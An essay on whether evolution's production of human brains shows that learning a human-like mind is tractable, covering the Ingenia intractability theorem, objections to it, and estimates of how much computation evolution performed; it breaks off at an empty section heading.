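# Could evolution have afforded an intractable search for the brain?

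## What is in dispute when evolution is offered as proof that a mind can be found?

The existence proof from evolution is an argument about how hard it is to find a mind. Natural selection produced human brains from ancestors that had no nervous system, so some physical process can find a human-like mind, and anyone who calls the task hopeless must have made a mistake. People usually direct the argument at theorists who accept that a machine could in principle have a human-like mind, but who hold that nobody can get one by training a machine on data, because the amount of computation grows too fast. Those theorists can reply that natural selection had billions of years and vast numbers of organisms to work with, and may have found the brain through a search too large for anyone to repeat.

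Evolution is a "search" only figuratively, since nobody was looking. Mutation produces new genotypes, some organisms leave more offspring than others, and over many generations populations move through the space of possible genotypes. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an online essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the breadth of human intelligence), distinguishes two algorithms: an inner one, which the brain runs to turn sensory input into motor commands, and an outer one, natural selection, which modifies the inner one. The dispute is about how much computation the outer algorithm required, which could be extremely large even if the brain itself takes little computation to run.

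This dispute is often confused with another, over whether a computer could run a mind at all. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that would produce it. It rejects the counter-argument that a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does because brains are physical and physical systems are computable. If the paper is right, it hardly matters how much computation evolution's search took, since no amount would produce a mind. The argument from evolution mainly addresses people who grant that a suitable program exists but deny that anyone can find it.

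### A lock with k switches

The dispute depends on a few terms from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the computing resources needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. A lock can illustrate these terms. It has $k$ switches, each either up or down, and opens at exactly one combination.

Suppose that each switch clicks when it reaches its correct position. Opening the lock then takes at most $k$ flips, so forty switches take at most forty seconds at one flip a second. If there is no feedback until every switch is right, the only method is exhaustive search, which means trying the $2^k$ possible settings one by one. Ten switches have 1,024 settings. Forty have about 1.1 trillion, which would take about 35,000 years to try at one a second.

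Complexity theorists use "problem" for a whole family of cases, such as "open any silent lock". An instance is one case of fixed size, such as a particular lock with forty switches. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size $k$, such as $k$, $k^2$ or $k^{10}$, and intractable if no method does. Opening clicking locks is tractable, and opening silent locks is intractable. Neither word applies to a single lock, because there is always a method that opens it immediately by entering its combination, even if nobody knows what the combination is.

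For a single lock, the question is whether opening it is affordable, meaning that it takes fewer resources than are actually available. A silent lock with twenty switches takes at most twelve days at one trial a second, so it is affordable for someone with two weeks to spare, even though silent locks as a family are intractable. A tractable method can also be unaffordable. A method that takes $k^{20}$ trials for $k$ switches counts as tractable, but with sixteen switches it needs about $10^{24}$ trials, more than anyone has time for.

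One more lock helps explain "NP-hard". This one is silent but comes with a wiring diagram that lists rules such as "switch 3 is up, or switch 7 is down, or switch 12 is up". The lock opens at any setting that obeys all the rules. Checking a proposed setting against the diagram is quick. Computer scientists call the problem of finding a setting that works satisfiability, or SAT. SAT is NP-hard, which means that a fast method that worked on every diagram would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most theorists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it, so they take NP-hardness as strong evidence of intractability.

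SAT is NP-hard because of its worst case, the hardest diagrams of a given size. Other SAT diagrams are easy. If every rule in a diagram involves only two switches, the problem is 2-SAT, which fast methods can solve even with thousands of switches. So a locksmith who knows only that SAT is NP-hard knows very little about how hard the particular diagram on the table is to solve.

### The Ingenia theorem

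Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical version of the pessimists' case in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to produce a human-like mind by machine learning and has far better conditions than any real engineer. They call this task AI-by-Learning, and their result, the Ingenia theorem, is that it is intractable.

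Ingenia can draw as many samples as time allows from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Each sample pairs a situation $s$ with a behaviour $b$ that a human might show in it, both written as strings of zeros and ones. The number $n$ is the maximum length of a situation and serves as the measure of its complexity. For each situation, some subset $B_s$ of all the possible behaviours $B$ counts as human-like. Ingenia also has a size limit $K$, which one can think of as the memory available to store a program. The task is to find a program no longer than $K$ that does better than random guessing. Write $p$ for the probability that the program, given a situation drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$, responds with a human-like behaviour. Write $c$ for the share of the behaviours in $B$ that belong to $B_s$, which is the success rate of random guessing. The program has to satisfy

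$$p \ge c + \epsilon(n),$$

where $\epsilon(n)$ is the margin by which it must beat guessing. Ingenia's method need not even deliver such a program every time, only with probability at least $\delta(n)$. The margin and the probability must both be "non-negligible", which means at least $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$ once $n$ is large. This is a very low bar. Take a case with two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, and let $n$ be 100 and $d$ be 2. Guessing succeeds half the time. A program that succeeds 50.01 per cent of the time would do, and so would a learning method that produced such a program once in ten thousand attempts.

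Van Rooij and colleagues also concede that the data contain no errors or sampling bias, and that Ingenia may use any learning method, including those not yet invented. They grant for the sake of argument that human cognition is a computation, which guarantees that a suitable program exists. They also allow every candidate program to run in polynomial time, so the difficulty they claim lies in finding the program, not in running it. That last concession makes evolution relevant, since evolution also had to arrive at something that runs efficiently.

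The proof works by reduction, showing that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be hard. In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives samples from a distribution over strings, each labelled 0 or 1, along with a limit on program size. They are promised that either some efficient program within the limit predicts every label correctly, or no program within the limit beats a coin toss by more than a negligible amount. Deciding which case holds is hard, even though the two cases are very different.

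Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. One could then settle Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Feed the samples to the learning method, with the same size limit, and collect the program that it returns.
2. Test that program on fresh samples and count its correct answers. Detecting an edge of $1/n^d$ over chance takes on the order of $n^{2d}$ samples, which is a polynomial number.
3. Repeat both steps a polynomial number of times and keep the program with the best score.
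4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, the learning method will almost certainly return a better-than-chance program in one of the runs. If none exists, no program within the size limit can beat chance by a detectable margin, so whatever the learning method returns will fail the test. The size limit is needed because a longer program might predict well in either case, and the test could not then tell the two cases apart. The procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, no fast learning method can exist.

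The intractability of Perfect-vs-Chance comes from Hirahara (2022), *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, and it rests on an assumption. Hirahara proved that learning efficient programs is NP-hard under randomized reductions, which may toss coins. The procedure above also tosses coins. Without any assumption, it therefore follows only that a fast solution to AI-by-Learning would give fast randomized algorithms for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. To conclude that there is no fast solution, one has to assume that some of those problems have no fast randomized algorithm (NP ⊄ BPP). Nearly all theorists believe this, so if the theorem fails to establish what it is meant to, this assumption is very unlikely to be the reason.

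Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that attempts to scale up to situations of human complexity will consume an "astronomical amount of resources", that claims that AGI is inevitable are false, and that any system engineers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that resembles a mind without approximating one.

### Does the theorem reach human minds?

Michael Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, thinks the proof concerns the wrong problem. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that $\mathcal{D}$ stands for the distribution of human behaviour in the informal argument, but for any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time in the proof. The reduction needs the second meaning, because the samples given to the learning method come from Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing to do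 with people. A method that learned well from human data and failed on everything else would not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so the proof does not rule it out.

He illustrates this by replacing "human behaviour" throughout the proof with "labels in ImageNet". ImageNet is a large collection of photographs used to train and test image recognition. Every line of the proof still holds, so ImageNet classification would be intractable, but neural networks learned to do it more than a decade ago. The proof would also imply that it is intractable to learn a task as simple as sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

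Van Rooij and colleagues partly answer this complaint in the theorem paper. They say that they are concerned with capacities that range over an unbounded set of situations, such as language and reasoning, and not with trivial computations or fixed problem spaces. That would exclude the brightness sorter and perhaps ImageNet. But although they meant to prove a result about these broad capacities, no step of the reduction uses this breadth, so the complaint that the proof goes through without the restriction still stands.

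Guerzhoy also reports a defence that he finds in the paper and attributes to van Rooij, that the distribution is not entirely arbitrary because a polynomial-time process must be able to generate it. He replies that this excludes far too little. It would still allow "behaviours" generated by a cryptographic hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to learn from examples, and nobody has shown that human behaviour contains anything like this.

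A defender might try to show that human data include the outputs of unlearnable algorithms, since people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any algorithm. Guerzhoy doubts that this repairs the proof. People have small working memories, so they write down their intermediate steps, and the learning problem may become much easier if the data include those steps. If someone removes them, the problem becomes artificial, like predicting messages that a person has encrypted with a secret key. He adds that every real learning method has a built-in bias towards some patterns, and that a suitable bias can make a particular problem easy when blind search would be hopeless.

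This objection seems right, and it defeats the theorem as a result about human minds. It doesn't show that learning a human-like mind is tractable, and Guerzhoy acknowledges that he hasn't proved this. In the lock analogy, van Rooij and her co-authors have shown that wiring diagrams in general are hard to find, but nobody has shown which kind of diagram the human mind is. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* surveys sceptical arguments and similarly concludes that even those that can be formalized are far from proof, usually because the cognitive science is too undeveloped or because worst-case results don't cover average-case difficulty.

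The low threshold causes another problem. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that existing AI systems fail to beat chance by even the margin their definition requires, and they cite rigorous tests in which systems deviate from people. But a system can deviate from people and still do far better than chance. A language model answering everyday questions gives acceptable replies far more often than a generator of random characters would, so for situations of ordinary length, AI systems seem to have met the threshold long ago. This does not refute the theorem, which concerns how the required computation grows as $n$ increases, because success at ordinary lengths covers only one range of sizes. However, the same defence could be used to explain away evolution's success.

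### From existing minds to a finite budget

The argument from evolution does not depend on whether this particular theorem holds. Learning or designing a mind might be intractable for some reason that nobody has yet proved, and the existence of human beings is supposed to rule that out in advance. Set out in premises, the argument runs:

1. Human minds exist.
2. Natural selection produced them, starting from organisms without minds.
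3. Natural selection had a finite amount of time and a finite number of organisms.
4. If a process with finite resources finds something, then finding it is not intractable.
5. Therefore finding a human-like mind is not intractable.

The first three premises are safe, but the fourth is false. A person can open a silent lock with twenty switches in two weeks, yet silent locks in general remain intractable. Success in a finite time shows that one instance was within the searcher's resources, or that the searcher was lucky. Intractability depends on how the work required grows across a family of instances, and a single success is evidence about only one of them.

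The number of trials one search took doesn't show how that number grows with the size of the problem. If we know only that a locksmith opened a sixteen-switch lock in 65,536 trials, we can't tell whether the locksmith used a method that takes $k^4$ trials for $k$ switches or tried all $2^k$ settings, because both take 65,536 trials when $k = 16$.

| Switches | Trials if the cost is $k^4$ | Trials if the cost is $2^k$ |
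|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 32 | 1,048,576 | about 4.3 billion |
| 64 | about 16.8 million | about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ |

At one trial a second, the lock with 64 switches takes about six months to open under the first formula and about 585 billion years under the second. We would need to see the locksmith open locks of several sizes, or know something about the method, such as whether the switches click, to tell which formula holds. Human minds are equivalent to a lock of only one size, so their existence can't settle the question on its own.

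The same gap between growth and size also weakens the pessimists' case. A theorem about how the required computation grows does not by itself establish the size at which it becomes infeasible, so the step from "intractable" to "astronomical at human complexity" needs a separate argument. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or of human ability, because its results mainly describe the limiting behaviour of deterministic, fully general solutions. That claim is too strong, because the Ingenia theorem also covers randomized methods, even when they are held to a very low standard. The objection is still correct about limiting behaviour and full generality.

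So the existence of minds does not refute intractability. This leaves open the reply that selection did find the brain, and could do so because it had a planet and billions of years. Readers of the theorem have made this reply in online discussion, but van Rooij and her co-authors do not use it in the main text of their paper. They mention evolution there only when citing earlier work, some of it their own, on whether cognitive capacities could have evolved.

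The reply is coherent, but evolution's total resources, though enormous, were finite, and a search that grows exponentially exhausts them quickly. With $N$ trials, exhaustive search can open a silent lock of about $\log_2 N$ switches. Doubling the number of trials adds only one switch, and multiplying it by a billion adds about thirty. Anyone who appeals to evolution's resources therefore needs to estimate how large they were (Ajeya Cotra's figure for all nervous systems in evolutionary history is about $10^{41}$ arithmetic operations) and how many switches the brain amounts to. If the brain has far more switches than those resources could cover, then selection cannot have found it through blind search on a vast scale, and either something made the search easier or evolution was lucky.

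Evolution also solved a different problem from AI-by-Learning. It had no samples of human behaviour to imitate and did not have to produce anything human, since any organism that left descendants would do. Its success is evidence about a learner's prospects only to the extent that the two problems are alike.

### Four readings of evolution's success

If human minds exist and the budget was finite, there are four things that evolution's success might mean.

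- *Tractable search.* The cost of evolving a mind grows no faster than a polynomial in the mind's complexity, and mutation with selection is a method that achieves this. On this reading the existence proof has the right conclusion, although its fourth premise is wrong.
- *Affordable but costly search.* The cost grows exponentially or nearly so, and at the size of the human brain it still fell within the budget. Somewhat more complex minds might then lie out of evolution's reach, and repeating the search for ours might lie out of anyone else's.
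- *Favourable landscape.* A fitness landscape assigns a reproductive success to every possible genotype, with neighbours one mutation apart. Perhaps searching such landscapes is hard in general, but the stretch that led to brains sloped upward, so that partial improvements paid off and selection could build on them. In effect, the switches clicked.
- *Luck.* A typical planet with Earth's resources would have failed. Minds arose here against the odds, and nobody is around to notice the planets where they did not.

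The favourable-landscape reading has a close parallel in biochemistry. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* argues that the AI system AlphaFold can predict the shapes of natural proteins, although the general folding problem is hard, because billions of years of selection have kept only sequences that fold reliably, "a tractable island inside an intractable ocean". The example shows how a problem can be hard in general but easy in the cases that matter, though whether anything similar holds for brains needs separate evidence.

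The claim that evolution's search was tractable and the claim that it was intractable but short enough to finish are incompatible, provided that both describe the same family of problems. This condition matters because a favourable landscape can fit either claim. Evolving an organism to suit an arbitrary environment might be intractable while evolving one to suit Earth's environments is tractable, just as 2-SAT is an easy special case of SAT, which is hard in general. Or a favourable landscape might only shorten an exponential search, by leaving fewer switches silent, until evolution could complete it.

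Luck conflicts with affordability if "affordable" means that the search was expected to need no more trials than Earth could run. It is compatible with everything else. A tractable search can still need more trials than one planet can run. A fitness landscape can slope upward nearly everywhere and still contain a few steps so improbable that most planets never get past them. And if an exhaustive search needs on average a thousand times as many trials as a planet like Earth can run, roughly one such planet in a thousand will complete it anyway, and only those planets will have observers.

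## How much computation has evolution done?

Published estimates of how much computation evolution has done range from about $10^{30}$ to about $10^{60}$, mostly because authors count different things. Some count organisms, while others count letters of DNA, the arithmetic operations that nervous systems perform, or the operations a computer would need to reproduce evolution. To know how large a search evolution could have carried out, we need the number of candidates it tried, and only the counts of organisms give that directly.

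### How many cells have ever lived?

Most organisms are single cells, so the largest count of candidates is the number of cells that have ever lived. The earth scientist Peter Crockford estimates this number at between $10^{39}$ and $10^{40}$ in *How much life has ever existed on Earth*.

The calculation starts with primary production, the process by which plants, algae and some microbes build organic molecules out of inorganic carbon. Today they take up about 200 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Oxygen isotopes in ancient salt deposits record how productive the biosphere was in the past. From these and other records, Crockford and his colleagues estimated in a 2023 study that about $10^{20}$ tonnes of carbon have passed through primary production since life began. They then calculated the ratio of cells to production today, when about $10^{30}$ cells are alive, and applied it to the total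 carbon.

At today's rate, $10^{20}$ tonnes would take only 500 million years. Life is probably at least 3.8 billion years old, so the biosphere must have been much less productive for most of its history. The same figures imply that today's cells replace themselves between two and twenty times a year, so the average cell lives between two and a half weeks and six months. That seems reasonable for microbes, many of which grow slowly outside the laboratory. The ratio is the least certain step, because ancient microbes that lived without oxygen may have needed more or less carbon per cell than modern ones.

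*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012), a paper on what human evolution implies for AI, cites a much vaguer estimate from Eric Baum that between $10^{30}$ and $10^{40}$ creatures have existed. The lower figure is no larger than the number of cells alive today, so it can only be right if "creatures" excludes microbes.

Each cell counts as one fitness evaluation, meaning one organism that lives and reproduces or fails to. The $10^{40}$ evaluations covered fewer than $10^{40}$ different genotypes, because a bacterium usually copies its genome without error, so most cells test a genotype that their parent has already tested. Nearly all of the cells were also microbes. Life existed for about three billion years before the first neuron, and the microbes that have lived since then are not ancestors of anything with a brain. The number of cells is therefore an upper bound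 on the number of genotypes evolution has tried, and a very loose upper bound on the number of brains.

### Counting letters of DNA

*An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) treats life as a huge parallel computer with DNA as its memory. There are about $5 \times 10^{30}$ bacteria and other prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus), with an average genome of 3.2 million letters, for a total of $1.6 \times 10^{37}$ letters. Plants have far fewer cells, about $2.4 \times 10^{28}$, but their genomes are nearly 2,000 times longer, so they hold about $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ letters. The total for all life is $5.3 \times 10^{37}$ letters, give or take $3.6 \times 10^{37}$, and animals hold less than one per cent of it.

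For the computer's speed, Landenmark and colleagues use transcription, in which an enzyme moves along a gene and copies it into RNA at about 30 letters a second. If enzymes transcribed all the DNA on Earth at once, the biosphere would perform

$$5.3 \times 10^{37} \times 30 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{39}$$

nucleotide operations per second. A biosphere of today's size would get through about $2 \times 10^{56}$ of them in 3.8 billion years.

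Living things come nowhere near this maximum. Landenmark and colleagues say that nobody knows what share of the world's DNA is active at any time, and that even *E. coli* in an active population at 37°C transcribe only about a quarter of their genes. In their abstract, they claim only that the rate exceeds $10^{24}$ per second, which is a factor of $10^{15}$ below the maximum. The multiplication is also flawed because it applies the speed of one enzyme, thirty letters a second, to every letter. That assumes an enzyme at every letter, but each enzyme covers dozens of letters.

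A more basic problem is that most transcription just keeps cells alive. A cell transcribes the same genes repeatedly, which doesn't test any new genotype. Copying DNA before a cell divides is closer to a search, because many mutations arise then. With $10^{39}$ to $10^{40}$ cells at 3.2 million letters each, life has copied roughly $3 \times 10^{45}$ to $3 \times 10^{46}$ letters, about ten orders of magnitude below the figure for transcription. Even this overstates the number of candidates, since it takes millions of copied letters to make one bacterium.

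### The evolution anchor

Cotra's figure of $10^{41}$ operations, known as the evolution anchor, is the estimate that comes up most often in arguments about AI. It comes from her 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the world, for which she wanted an amount of computation that would probably be enough to produce a human-level mind. Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the derivation, which has three factors:

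- *Time.* Virtually all animals have neurons, so the first neurons probably appeared around the time that animals split from other complex life. That was about $6 \times 10^8$ years ago, or roughly $10^{16}$ seconds.
- *Population.* Between $10^{20}$ and $10^{22}$ nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, are alive at any moment. Cotra takes $10^{21}$ and assumes that the number was similar in the past.
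- *Rate.* Each nematode's nervous system does the equivalent of about $10^4$ FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer.

The total is therefore

$$10^{16}\ \text{s} \times 10^{21} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP/s} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The rounding is off by about a factor of two, since $6 \times 10^8$ years is nearly $2 \times 10^{16}$ seconds, but this hardly matters when uncertainty about the nematode population alone could move the answer by a factor of ten in either direction. The rate of computation is harder to pin down. The best-studied nematode, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, so $10^4$ FLOP per second amounts to roughly one operation per synapse per second, and nobody knows whether that is the right count. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt note that the human brain estimates in Joe Carlsmith's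 review range from $10^{12}$ to $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP per second, a spread of more than nine orders of magnitude. A nematode's nervous system is much simpler, but estimating its computation raises the same question of what counts as an operation.

This estimate uses nematodes to stand in for all animals. Seven billion people at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second each perform $7 \times 10^{24}$, nearly as much as the nematodes' $10^{25}$. But the human population has only recently been this large. Shulman and Bostrom put it at under $10^7$ before agriculture, when humans would have performed at most a thousandth of what the nematodes did. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a retrospective on Cotra's forecast, says the anchor correctly treats all animals except nematodes as negligible.

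Insects make that less certain. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that there are about $10^{19}$ insects, which would have $10^{24}$ neurons in total if each had as many as a fruit fly, about $10^5$. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra's rate comes to about 33 FLOP per second per neuron. At that rate the insects would perform $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP per second, three times as much as the nematodes. But Shulman and Bostrom chose the fruit fly's neuron count as a high estimate, and say that most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons. With 3,000 neurons each, the insects would perform about a tenth as much as the nematodes. Leaving them out is acceptable in an estimate that is uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

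### What would it cost to simulate every neuron?

Shulman and Bostrom ask how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution by simulating animals' nervous systems. They multiply the number of insect neurons by ten to account for small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, which gives $10^{25}$ neurons alive at any time. To simulate a billion years of these nervous systems in one year, they estimate, a computer would need to run at between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ FLOP per second, depending on how detailed the neuron model is.

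Those are rates for a one-year run. A year has about $3 \times 10^7$ seconds, so the totals would be $3 \times 10^{38}$ to $3 \times 10^{51}$ FLOP. The lower end does not follow from the factors they give, however. Their cheapest model of a neuron costs about 1 FLOP per second, and $10^{25}$ neurons at that cost, run a billion times faster than life, need $10^{34}$ FLOP per second, not $10^{31}$. Working directly from their factors gives these totals:

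| Model of a neuron | FLOP per second for each neuron | Total for $10^{25}$ neurons over a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-level model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | $3 \times 10^{41}$ to $3 \times 10^{42}$ |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | $3 \times 10^{44}$ |
| Electrically realistic (Hodgkin–Huxley) | 1,200,000 | $4 \times 10^{47}$ |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | $10^9$ to $10^{10}$ | $4 \times 10^{50}$ to $4 \times 10^{51}$ |

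With the correction, the model that needs the least computation gives a total close to Cotra's $10^{41}$. This agreement is partly luck, because Cotra counts worms and estimates computation per synapse, while Shulman and Bostrom count mainly insects and estimate it per neuron.

The estimates in the table span ten orders of magnitude entirely because of the choice of model. Every row covers the same animals and the same history of natural selection. So an estimate in FLOP depends partly on how much of a neuron's chemistry one chooses to count, and learning more about evolutionary history would not settle that choice.

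### Did the environment do some of the work?

Sempere objects that the anchor counts what neurons do but leaves out the world they respond to. Neurons fire because of what the animal sees, touches or smells, so rerunning evolution would require computing the animal's surroundings as well. He compares this to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go and has to keep track of the board as well as run its neural network. He does not say how large the error is, but his examples of environments range from the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about $5 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per second, to a planet the size of Earth with a detailed atmosphere. Misha Yagudin, whom he consulted, said that an extra 10 per cent would be within the model's precision but that a factor of $10^{10}$ would be "a disaster".

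Ahuja and Schmidt try to estimate this. Running Minecraft's hardware for $10^{16}$ seconds would take $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, and running an atmospheric simulation on one supercomputer for the same time would take about $4 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP. Both are so far below $10^{41}$ that adding them makes a negligible difference.

But this assumes that $10^{21}$ worms can share a single copy of Minecraft. If each worm needed its own world at that level of detail, simulating each world would take $5 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per second, fifty million times the $10^4$ needed for the worm's nervous system. This would raise the total to about $5 \times 10^{48}$. The real requirement presumably lies somewhere between one shared world and one for each worm, because neighbouring worms share the same soil.

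A blogger called Meandering Moose gives an estimate at the high end, arguing that evolution changes DNA and so the simulation should follow individual molecules. Moose takes $10^{10}$ people with $10^{28}$ atoms each, multiplies by $10^6$ to cover other organisms and the environment, and assumes one FLOP per atom per second. Over $10^{16}$ seconds this comes to $10^{60}$ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think that one FLOP per atom is much too low, because atoms interact and the computation required grows faster than their number. They also find the factor of $10^6$ arbitrary, and doubt that every atom in every human body mattered to the evolution of intelligence.

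They distinguish the computation evolution used from the computation humans would need to simulate it, which answers most of this. Sempere's objection is right about the simulation, since a complex environment makes evolution harder to repeat. But natural selection did not have to simulate the physical world, so the complexity of soil chemistry did not increase the number of organisms in its search.

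### Bounds from energy

Another approach avoids counting animals. Computation uses energy, and the supply of energy on Earth is well known. Ahuja and Schmidt describe a calculation by Ege Erdil that starts from the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. At a temperature of 3 kelvin, close to that of outer space, the limit is about $3 \times 10^{-23}$ joules. Erdil takes Earth's energy budget to be $4 \times 10^{24}$ joules a year, which would pay for about $10^{47}$ erasures. He then makes deductions:

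- two or three orders of magnitude because one FLOP takes between 100 and 1,000 erasures;
- four or five because real physical systems do not reach the Landauer limit;
- two or three because most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution;
- two because Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3.

This leaves between $10^{34}$ and $10^{37}$ FLOP a year. Erdil settles on $10^{36}$, which gives $10^{45}$ over a billion years.

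Ahuja and Schmidt consider the Landauer limit too generous, so they use the efficiency of the human body or brain instead. They assume that the average joule reaching Earth yields less computation than the average joule a human uses. Their upper bounds are about $2 \times 10^{40}$ FLOP using the whole body's energy consumption and $6 \times 10^{40}$ using the brain's, about four to six orders of magnitude below the bounds based on the Landauer limit. Their best guesses are $2 \times 10^{37}$ and $9 \times 10^{37}$. If these upper bounds were correct, Cotra's $10^{41}$ would be slightly more than nervous systems could have done.

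Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bound on evolution's computation probably doesn't hold up. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second it performs $5 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, Earth's energy budget over a billion years, $4 \times 10^{33}$ joules, would allow $2 \times 10^{47}$ FLOP, about three million times the upper bound. Ahuja and Schmidt must have made further deductions, presumably in the accompanying spreadsheet, but a bound that depends on unexplained deductions is weak. They published the work as a draft that might not be fully checked.

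The supply of food sets a firmer upper limit. Nervous systems can only use energy that some organism has captured, and Crockford's $10^{20}$ tonnes of carbon account for nearly all the energy that organisms have captured since life began. Sugar holds about 39,000 joules per gram of carbon, so the total is about $4 \times 10^{30}$ joules. If all of it had gone into nervous systems as efficient as the human brain, they would have performed $2 \times 10^{44}$ FLOP. Cotra's figure is well within the available energy, since performing $10^{25}$ FLOP per second at the brain's efficiency takes $2 \times 10^{11}$ watts, less than a thousandth of the power that primary production captures today. Both calculations assume that the human brain performs $10^{15}$ FLOP per second.

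Alexander's retrospective gives the evolution anchor as $10^{45}$ FLOP, which is Erdil's figure rather than Cotra's. Alexander offers no new derivation, so this looks like a slip rather than a revision. The corrections he discusses concern how fast AI companies' computing power and algorithms have improved. He also notes that dropping every anchor except the most plausible one, which is based on a single human brain, would barely change the forecast. The evolution anchor had only 10 per cent of the weight in that forecast, so forecasters have had little reason to refine it.

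Erdil suggests one further increase in the estimate, of up to six orders of magnitude, in case Earth was unusually lucky. This increase applies to the computation a typical planet would need, not to the amount evolution did on Earth.

### Operations are not candidates

None of the figures in FLOP says how many candidates evolution tried. The cost of a search has two parts:

$$\text{total cost} = \text{candidates tried} \times \text{cost of trying each}.$$

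Suppose one locksmith tries a setting on a silent lock every second, while another needs an hour for each attempt because the switches are stiff. After a year, the second has worked as hard as the first but has tried only 1/3,600 as many settings. We therefore can't work out how many settings a locksmith has tried from effort alone.

In evolution, each candidate is an organism, and testing it means letting it live. Shulman and Bostrom note that in evolutionary algorithms, which are programs that imitate natural selection, evaluating candidates typically takes the most computation. For an animal with a brain, the evaluation includes growing the brain, learning with it and using it for a lifetime. All those neural operations yield one result, the number of offspring the animal leaves.

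The number of animals is easy to estimate from Cotra's own inputs. Suppose that nematodes go through 100 generations a year. Then the number that have lived since the first neurons is

$$10^{21} \times 100 \times 6 \times 10^{8} = 6 \times 10^{31}.$$

A nematode performs about $3 \times 10^9$ FLOP in its life of a hundredth of a year, which is why the number of operations is nearly ten orders of magnitude larger than the number of animals. Using $10^{41}$ as the number of trials would overstate evolution's search by a factor of about two billion.

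The assumed rate of 100 generations a year is probably too high. *C. elegans* can reproduce that fast in a warm laboratory with plenty of food, but worms in cold or dry soil take longer. With ten generations a year and the lowest population estimate, the total falls to $6 \times 10^{29}$. The total could also be too low, because a count of living worms misses most of those that die very young, and each of them was also a failed candidate. A laboratory *C. elegans* lays about 300 eggs, so including them could add two orders of magnitude or slightly more. A fair range for animals seems to be $10^{30}$ to $10^{34}$.

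Each trial of a candidate brain also took far more computation as brains grew. A human brain running at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second for 25 years performs nearly $10^{24}$ FLOP, as much as about 250 trillion nematodes do in their lifetimes. The same $10^{41}$ FLOP would be enough for about $3 \times 10^{31}$ nematodes but only about $10^{17}$ humans. Large animals are also fewer and slower to breed, which further limits the number of trials.

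### How many of them were our ancestors' relatives?

Most of the worms in this count belonged to lineages that did not lead to humans. A useful mutation in a nematode today cannot be passed on to humans, because nematodes have no human descendants. Cotra's calculation treats $10^{21}$ as the average size of our ancestors' population, but that is the present population of all nematodes, a phylum of many separate species. In each generation, the selection that led to human brains could act only on members of the species we descend from.

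For the most recent stretch, a rough count is possible. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil thinks that the capacities that matter for general intelligence developed within the last ten million years, since about the time our ancestors parted from those of gorillas. Take Shulman and Bostrom's $10^7$ as the population throughout, although they give it as an upper limit for humans before agriculture and earlier apes may have been more or less numerous. With an assumed 20 years per generation, there were 500,000 generations, and

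$$10^{7} \times 5 \times 10^{5} = 5 \times 10^{12}$$

individuals. That is five trillion, compared with $6 \times 10^{31}$ for nematodes.

Our own lineage's share of evolution's search depends heavily on the unit. At $10^{15}$ FLOP per second per brain, which is too high for the earlier apes, the brains of those ten million years performed about $3 \times 10^{36}$ FLOP, or about one part in 30,000 of the evolution anchor. If we instead count individuals, each of which is one candidate in the search, our lineage accounts for about one part in $10^{19}$ of all animals.

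There are no comparable population figures for older ancestors. If we generously assume that the species we descend from always had a trillion members and a new generation every year, that makes $6 \times 10^{20}$ individuals over $6 \times 10^8$ years, eleven orders of magnitude below the count of nematodes. Other species affected the search, because predators, prey and competitors shaped the conditions in which our ancestors survived or died, but their own mutations were not candidates for becoming a human brain.

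How far back to count depends on which parts of the problem were hard. Shulman and Bostrom cite Shane Legg for the view that only the period since nervous systems appeared matters, and Baum for the opposing view that some important steps came earlier. One of Baum's examples is the organization of genomes, which may make useful variations easier to produce. If Baum is right, some of the $10^{40}$ cells should be counted after all, though only those in lineages that led to animals. On Erdil's view, the decisive part of the search used a few trillion apes and humans, who inherited everything evolution had already produced.

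### Effort spent on other things

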